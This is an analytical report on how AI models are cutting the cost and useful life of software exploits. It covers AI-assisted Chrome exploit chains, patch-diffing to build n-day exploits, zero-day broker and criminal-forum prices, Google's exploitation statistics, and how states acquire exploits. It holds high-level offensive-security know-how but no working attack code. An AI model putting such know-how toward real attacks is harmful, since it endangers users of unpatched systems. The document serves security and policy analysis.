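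Pedhapati now thinks exploit development is largely solved for anyone who can pay for enough computing. An exploit can be built in steps, and a model can test whether each step worked before trying the next, so it can discard failures without a person's help. Pedhapati also cites ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit-building, on which models score higher as more money is spent running them. This argument is good where progress is easy to measure, but it applies less well to choosing a target or deciding which of several half-finished routes deserves another week.

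Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes people doing much of that choosing. Three people, working part-time with Gemini, Claude and Codex, found their first flaw in March 2026 and had a reliable exploit by early June. Quang Luong, who found all five flaws, had almost no experience with browsers. The team decides what information to give the models, and considers this the decisive factor in finding the flaws. When Claude could not move the exploit from a test program into the real browser, a hint of a few words was enough for it to continue.

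AI was most useful to Calif in making the exploit reliable. The team had a working demonstration at the start of May, but it failed too often. With very little guidance, Claude and Codex adjusted how the exploit arranged memory until it worked almost every time. The researchers say they could have done this themselves but preferred to spend the time on other things. This is one of the more valuable savings for a seller, because an exploit that works only sometimes is worth much less to a government.

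### XBOW's six days

XBOW, whose AI tool had topped HackerOne's US ranking a year earlier, got the furthest into Chrome. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) says in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that the company split the work into parallel searches, each with a narrow goal such as escaping one of the sandboxes. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, read source code, tested ideas and built the stages of the exploit. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which pieces to combine.

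The six days, from 2 to 7 August, followed months of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). The August chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws. XBOW had built the stages so that it could replace one without redoing the others, and it had spares ready. A seller who wants to guarantee delivery may have to pay for more flaws than the chain uses.

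Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a Chrome chain would have taken four people six to nine months. At $200 an hour and 160 hours a month, that is about $770,000 to $1.15 million. The August chain cost $40,000 in AI charges plus, at the same hourly rate, perhaps $15,000 for one researcher's very long week. If the first chain kept three people busy for its full two months, their time would add about $190,000. Excluding the first chain's AI charges, the two chains together would still cost no more than a third of the old price of one. XBOW sells AI hacking tools, so it has a reason to make the contrast look large. But Calif similarly estimates that top firms used to need six months to a year of nearly full-time work for an effort like its own.

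In 2025 Google paid a researcher $250,000 for a single flaw that allowed an escape from the Chrome sandbox. XBOW had to supply a full exploit chain to earn the same amount, which by August 2026 was the most Google offered for any one Chrome report. Two awards are thin evidence, but they are consistent with a market in which the buyer expects more work for the same money. XBOW's reward is a poor guide to what a secret buyer would pay.

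In October, Anthropic reported still broader results in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which describes five attacks built with an unreleased model. The attacks were lab tests, and the flaws have been fixed, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). The Chrome attack combined four flaws and opened another program within seconds of a web page loading, according to InternetUA's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android за секунди* (2026). The Linux attack gave full control of a server without a password, but only with a particular network configuration. The Windows attack could only crash a server.

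One company would struggle to keep this ability out of the market. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from training specifically for that task. Other developers are pursuing the same improvements, and XBOW needed only a model that anyone could buy.

### Phones

Phone makers are still adding protections. The iPhone 17, released in September 2025, introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which gives each block of memory a hidden tag and lets a program use the block only through a pointer (a memory address) with a matching tag. In the photo example, the spilled data would run into a block with a different tag, and the phone would stop the app before the attacker gained anything. The flaw would remain, but the attacker would need another way to use it or another flaw. In the model's terms, the protection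 raises C, the cost of an attempt, and lowers p, the chance that the attempt succeeds.

A month later Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million for chains that can do what "sophisticated mercenary spyware attacks" do. The total can exceed $5 million with bonuses for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional high-security setting, and for finding flaws in test versions of Apple's software, according to the company's announcement in Schneier (2025), *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*. That total reaches the low end of Crowdfense's $5–7 million range for an iPhone chain. The increase suggests Apple did not expect such chains to become cheap soon, though it may also have wanted to outbid spyware firms for researchers' work.

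Anthropic's October tests included one attack on a phone. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model extracted files from a locked Pixel 9, but InternetUA notes that the attacker needed to connect a USB cable. Such an attack would help police who have seized a phone, but not a spy agency whose target is in another country. The Safari attack let a malicious website access other websites' data, which falls well short of controlling an iPhone.

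Neither result gives a cost for the kind of chain that Crowdfense prices in the millions. The savings on Chrome may not fully carry over to the iPhone, because agents can read Chrome's source code, while Apple keeps much of the iPhone's private. Anthropic's Windows attack suggests that a model can attack software whose source code isn't public, but crashing a server is much easier than silently taking over a phone.

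### Do high prices show that discovery is still scarce?

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, thinks the most valuable discoveries are as scarce as ever. Vlcek accepts that shallow flaws and exploits for already disclosed flaws have lost most of their value. But the top broker price rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now $7 million to $9 million. Vlcek argues that the new supply would have pushed prices down if AI were turning discovery into a commodity.

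The prices Vlcek gives as current match those Crowdfense posted in 2024. They were set before anyone built the Chrome chains described above, so they don't reflect any effect those chains had on the market. Buyers of a chain also pay for more than discovery. If better protections made exploits harder to build, prices could have risen even while flaws became easier to find.

Vlcek also argues, without relying on prices, that a seller who uses a public model cannot promise the secrecy that buyers pay for, because other users of the same model tend to find the same flaws. The WordPress case fits this argument well. Kues used a public model and a lightly adapted public prompt, so many other people could have found the same flaw for about the same money.

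The Chrome cases are less clear. Calif, XBOW and Pedhapati's model each began with a different flaw in Maglev, a part of V8 that makes JavaScript run faster. This could mean that AI leads different teams to the same parts of the code, but fixing one flaw would not have stopped the other two attacks. Vlcek reports that when different AI systems search the same code, their findings barely overlap. If that is typical, a seller with an unusual method can still find flaws that nobody else has, while one who relies on a standard prompt may be selling flaws that several others already know about.

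## How long exploits stay useful and how criminals and states respond

AI can lower the value of an exploit without making it cheaper to build. The more people search a piece of software, the sooner one of them finds and reports the flaw an exploit uses, and a patch then ends the exploit's useful life. If each searcher has a 1% chance per year of finding a flaw and getting it fixed, six independent searchers together have about a 6% chance, close to the rediscovery rate that RAND estimated before AI, and sixty have a 45% chance. If exploits stopped working for other reasons as often as before, going from six searchers to sixty would cut the most a buyer should pay for access worth $1 million a year from nearly $7 million to about $1.4 million.

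However, sixty teams using the same AI model are not independent, so a buyer needs to know both whether the exploit works and whether other people's models can find the flaw.

### The half-day

Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a New York security firm, introduces the term "half-day" in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026). A half-day is technically a zero-day, but it is in software that AI models search so heavily that the buyer has to assume the exploit will be short-lived. D'Antoine writes that the flaw is "halfway to n" even before a researcher finds it.

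D'Antoine expects this to affect the most popular products first. Many of the best exploit developers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help train models on their own expertise, and widely used software is a natural choice for that training. Ptacek expects AI to matter most for neglected products such as routers. Both could be right. Router exploits could get cheaper because they cost less to make, as Ptacek's argument suggests, and browser exploits could get cheaper because they stop working sooner, as d'Antoine's does.

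Buyers already took a risk, because they usually cannot inspect an exploit before paying for it, and it may lose its value while they decide. AI adds to the risk. Other people may find the flaw with the same method. The seller may have used a model run by a hostile third party, which could then learn of the flaw. A rival may already own the same exploit, or the buyer may already have a near-copy. A seller could try to reassure the buyer by showing that popular models don't find the flaw in the same code, but running this test on someone else's model could itself reveal the flaw.

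D'Antoine expects the supply of half-days to swing quickly between too many and too few, depending on the product, the type of exploit, the time of year and which open models are ahead. A new model could cause a glut and then a shortage. In the first weeks, many sellers would find the same flaws and undercut one another. The software's maker would then run the same model and patch most of those flaws in one release, leaving buyers to compete for the few exploits that still worked. Chrome's two releases with 1,072 security fixes show how many flaws a maker can now remove at once. D'Antoine gives no sales figures to support the forecast. If it is right, any single price would be a poor guide to the market.

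Finding bugs faster does not shorten an exploit's life by the same amount, because the fix still has to reach people's devices. Ellis cites a public tracker of exploited zero-days in which the median time from a publicly known attack to a patch is about 15 days. Other companies may then need weeks to pass the patch on. Ellis gives the example of a maker that finds a bug five days earlier but has to send the fix through a six-week process.

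### From patch to attack

Once a flaw is patched, it is no longer a zero-day, but attackers can find it by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. In the earlier example of an app that previews photos, the patch would add a check on the size of the image. An attacker who noticed the check could build a photo that is too large and test it on an unpatched copy of the app. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks. AI can read the changes, propose an attack and test it, and Hacktron's Chrome exploits started from published fixes in this way. AI therefore makes n-days a cheaper substitute for zero-days.

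In *Zero Day Clock*'s data on 3,533 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits, the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 4.9 months in 2023, 56 days in 2024 and 23 days in 2025. The average excludes the most extreme tenth of cases. OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* puts the latest figure at one day. According to CNews' *«Информзащита»: время появления эксплойтов после публикации CVE сократилось до 12 часов* (2026), the Russian security company Informzashchita says exploits now appear within 12 hours of a vulnerability's publication.

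Such averages probably exaggerate the fall. If they group flaws by year of disclosure, exploits for flaws from 2018 have had eight years to appear, while exploits for flaws from 2025 have had little more than one. Suppose half of all exploits always appeared after one month and the other half after three years. The average would drop from 18.5 months for 2018 to one month for 2025, even though exploits were appearing no faster, because the slower half for 2025 would not exist yet.

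One well-documented case is firmer evidence of how quickly attackers exploit a disclosed flaw. Hacktron's AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let a stranger run commands without logging in. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure in February 2026, and five more groups within seven days. Hacktron had found the flaw for defenders, but the attackers used it on organisations that had not patched in time. Google did not say whether these attackers used AI.

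### What Google counted

The broadest recent statistics come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, as far as Google could see. Exploitation nevertheless increased:

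| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities seen exploited | 127 | 141 |
| The same, per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days exploited per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to n-days. Exploited vulnerabilities rose by about seven a month and zero-days by about three, so n-days account for only a narrow majority of the growth, roughly four of the seven. The researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse patches, announcements and demonstration code than to discover new flaws.

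Three more zero-days a month is also a large increase by past standards. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 90 in 2025 and that the yearly total had stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. At 11 a month, the 2026 total would be about 132. Cheaper exploits are one possible reason. Owners who expect their exploits to stop working soon may also use them earlier and on more targets, which makes the exploits easier to detect. The count could then rise even if nobody were producing more exploits.

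The counts leave out zero-days that nobody has detected, which are the ones governments pay most for. Google's past totals can therefore change as old attacks come to light (Tarre, 2026, *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*). The total of 141 also covers only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the eight months (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). It excludes attacks on older flaws, which are a large part of criminal business.

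Counts also depend on definitions. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, listed 70 vulnerabilities for August 2026 alone, half of Google's total for eight months, because it includes flaws that someone has turned into a usable attack. No one can say what share of new flaws AI found, because vulnerability records have no standard field for it and cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own systems without publishing a record. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google's researchers attribute much of this gap to people assigning AI agents mostly to sensitive systems.

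### What criminals buy

In May 2026 Google attributed an AI-developed zero-day exploit to an attacker for the first time. Earlier cases may exist, since attackers have no reason to reveal how they work. Criminals can also rent AI tools instead of building their own. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) reports on research by the security company Trellix on AI attack tools that criminals sell by subscription, advertised for as little as $8. The Russian security company BI.ZONE saw the share of attacks that exploit vulnerabilities rise again in 2026 after falling in 2025, and thinks attackers' use of AI may be a reason (CNews, *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти*, 2026).

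BI.ZONE also studied advertisements for zero-day exploits on criminal forums from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and WordPress for 15%. Most of the WordPress offers were for flaws in third-party plugins, and only one was for a flaw in WordPress itself. One seller offered five flaws in a single plugin, LiteSpeed Cache. Fortinet's firewalls and related products accounted for 7% of the offers, according to Antipov (2026) in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*. About a third of the exploits let an attacker run code remotely, and another 27% gave an attacker already inside a computer more control over it. Some sales closed in less than six hours.

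Of the vulnerabilities that cybercriminals offered for sale, 77% never received a public description, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). If the exploits were real, many of these flaws stayed secret for months while AI searches multiplied, which is evidence against such exploits having very short useful lives. But some of the advertised flaws may have been fake, and those would never receive a public description either. Only a quarter of the advertisements claimed that the exploit worked on the current version of the software, as a true zero-day normally should.

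The published accounts of BI.ZONE's study give no prices. Other advertisements list prices, but they are hard to trust. In May 2026 a seller wanted $80,000 for an exploit against Joomla, a rival of WordPress, according to Positive Technologies. The company's *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records a late-April offer of a full iPhone chain for $17,000, or $900 to $3,000 for buyers willing to share it. Crowdfense's posted price for a zero-click iPhone chain starts at $5 million, about 300 times as much. A seller with a working chain would have little reason to accept $17,000, so the offer is more likely to be a fraud, or something much weaker than advertised, than a sign that iPhone exploits have become cheap.

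Most criminals do not need a zero-day. On the forums examined in Trend Micro's *AI時代に古い脆弱性のリスクが増大*, 70% of the exploits that buyers requested were for flaws at least two years old, and 8% were for flaws 10 to 15 years old. These exploits keep working because many organisations don't install patches. Trend Micro's *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk* reports that more than 270,000 systems were still exposed to SMBGhost, a Windows flaw from 2020, in February 2026. It describes the market for old exploits as stable and cheap. AI can add new n-day exploits to this market, but it cannot greatly reduce prices that were already low, so any effect is more likely to be on the number of attacks.

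### How the United States and China get exploits

Intelligence agencies have more use for secrecy, and the United States buys much of it from specialist contractors such as Trenchant, Peter Williams's former employer. These contractors do not sell to everyone who can pay. Dowd recalls, in Ellis's paraphrase, that Azimuth took on new customers only when existing ones introduced them, and that even agencies from the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) first had to convince it that they would keep the exploit secret and use it acceptably. This reliance on trust slows price competition, because an unknown researcher with a cheap AI-built exploit chain may have no way to reach the best-paying buyers.

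When a US agency holds a flaw, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the software's maker, in a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They weigh what spies and police could gain from the flaw against the harm if someone else used it against Americans. The 2017 charter for the process lets agreements with outside partners restrict disclosure, so a seller's terms can limit what the government discloses about an exploit it buys. If AI makes rediscovery more common, the case for secrecy weakens, because a flaw that others will soon find provides less intelligence and poses more danger.

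China collects flaws by law as well as by purchase. Its rules require newly discovered vulnerabilities to reach the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Ellis writes that the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, sees them early. He cites research showing that China's national vulnerability database published flaws before the US database in 43% of cases overall, but in only 3% of cases where Chinese state-linked groups were exploiting the flaw. This suggests that officials hold back the useful ones. If Chinese companies find more flaws with AI, the state receives more of them without paying a broker.

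China also buys exploits. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* reports that the Nvwa Project, whose website is now defunct, published a Chinese price list. On that list, flaws in firewalls and other edge devices were much cheaper than exploits for users' own devices. Crowdfense's list has the same pattern, so the difference is not limited to Western brokers.

Short exploit lifetimes may also hurt the two countries differently. In an Atlantic Council report that Ellis cites, Winnona DeSombre Bernsen describes elite Chinese teams using an exploit first and then passing it to less skilled teams, often after someone has detected the first attacks. In 2021 one Chinese group exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, two days before anyone reported it to Microsoft. Several others began attacking widely within 24 hours of the patch. Western agencies more often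 want an exploit to stay hidden, so it loses most of its value to them once detected. A half-day that lasts three months might be a poor purchase for an agency that wants to watch one official for years, but still be useful to teams that move quickly through many unpatched networks. Much espionage doesn't fit either pattern neatly, and Chinese groups also keep long-term access to important networks.

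Agencies could respond by using AI to build exploits instead of buying them. D'Antoine suggests that some customers may believe they now have a shortcut to everything they need, but this is a seller's view of what buyers expect and doesn't show that any agency has cut its purchases. Spyware companies have both the skills and the demand to build more exploits. TechInformed reports that in 2025, for the first time since Google began keeping track, Google attributed more exploited zero-days to spyware companies than to state espionage groups. That count does not show how the companies built or bought the exploits. A company with many clients can spread the cost of replacing an exploit chain that stops working, which a single agency cannot do.

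### Who gains first

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and attack. It expected a divide by 2027 between systems that keep up with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that do not. The BeyondTrust attacks fit this forecast. But faster attacks on some flaws would not necessarily increase the total damage, since attackers still leave most flaws alone and defenders can use the same models to decide which patches are urgent. PentesterLab similarly argued in March 2026 that people who think AI's discoveries mainly help attackers overlook how they help defenders.

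Bruce Schneier has argued since at least 2021 that AI vulnerability discovery will help attackers at first, because old and vulnerable code stays in use, but will help defenders in the long run. A software maker can find and fix flaws in its own code before release, whereas an attacker has to find one the maker missed. In February 2026 he quoted Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6 finding serious flaws, some of them decades old, in code that fuzzers had tested for years. If AI can clean up code like that, the stock of old flaws may eventually shrink.

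Finding a flaw does not fix it, which is a problem for Schneier's long-run prediction. Anthropic, for example, reported a backlog of unpatched flaws. Using AI to write more patches would help with that backlog, but not with routers whose manufacturers have gone out of business or servers that nobody has updated since 2020.
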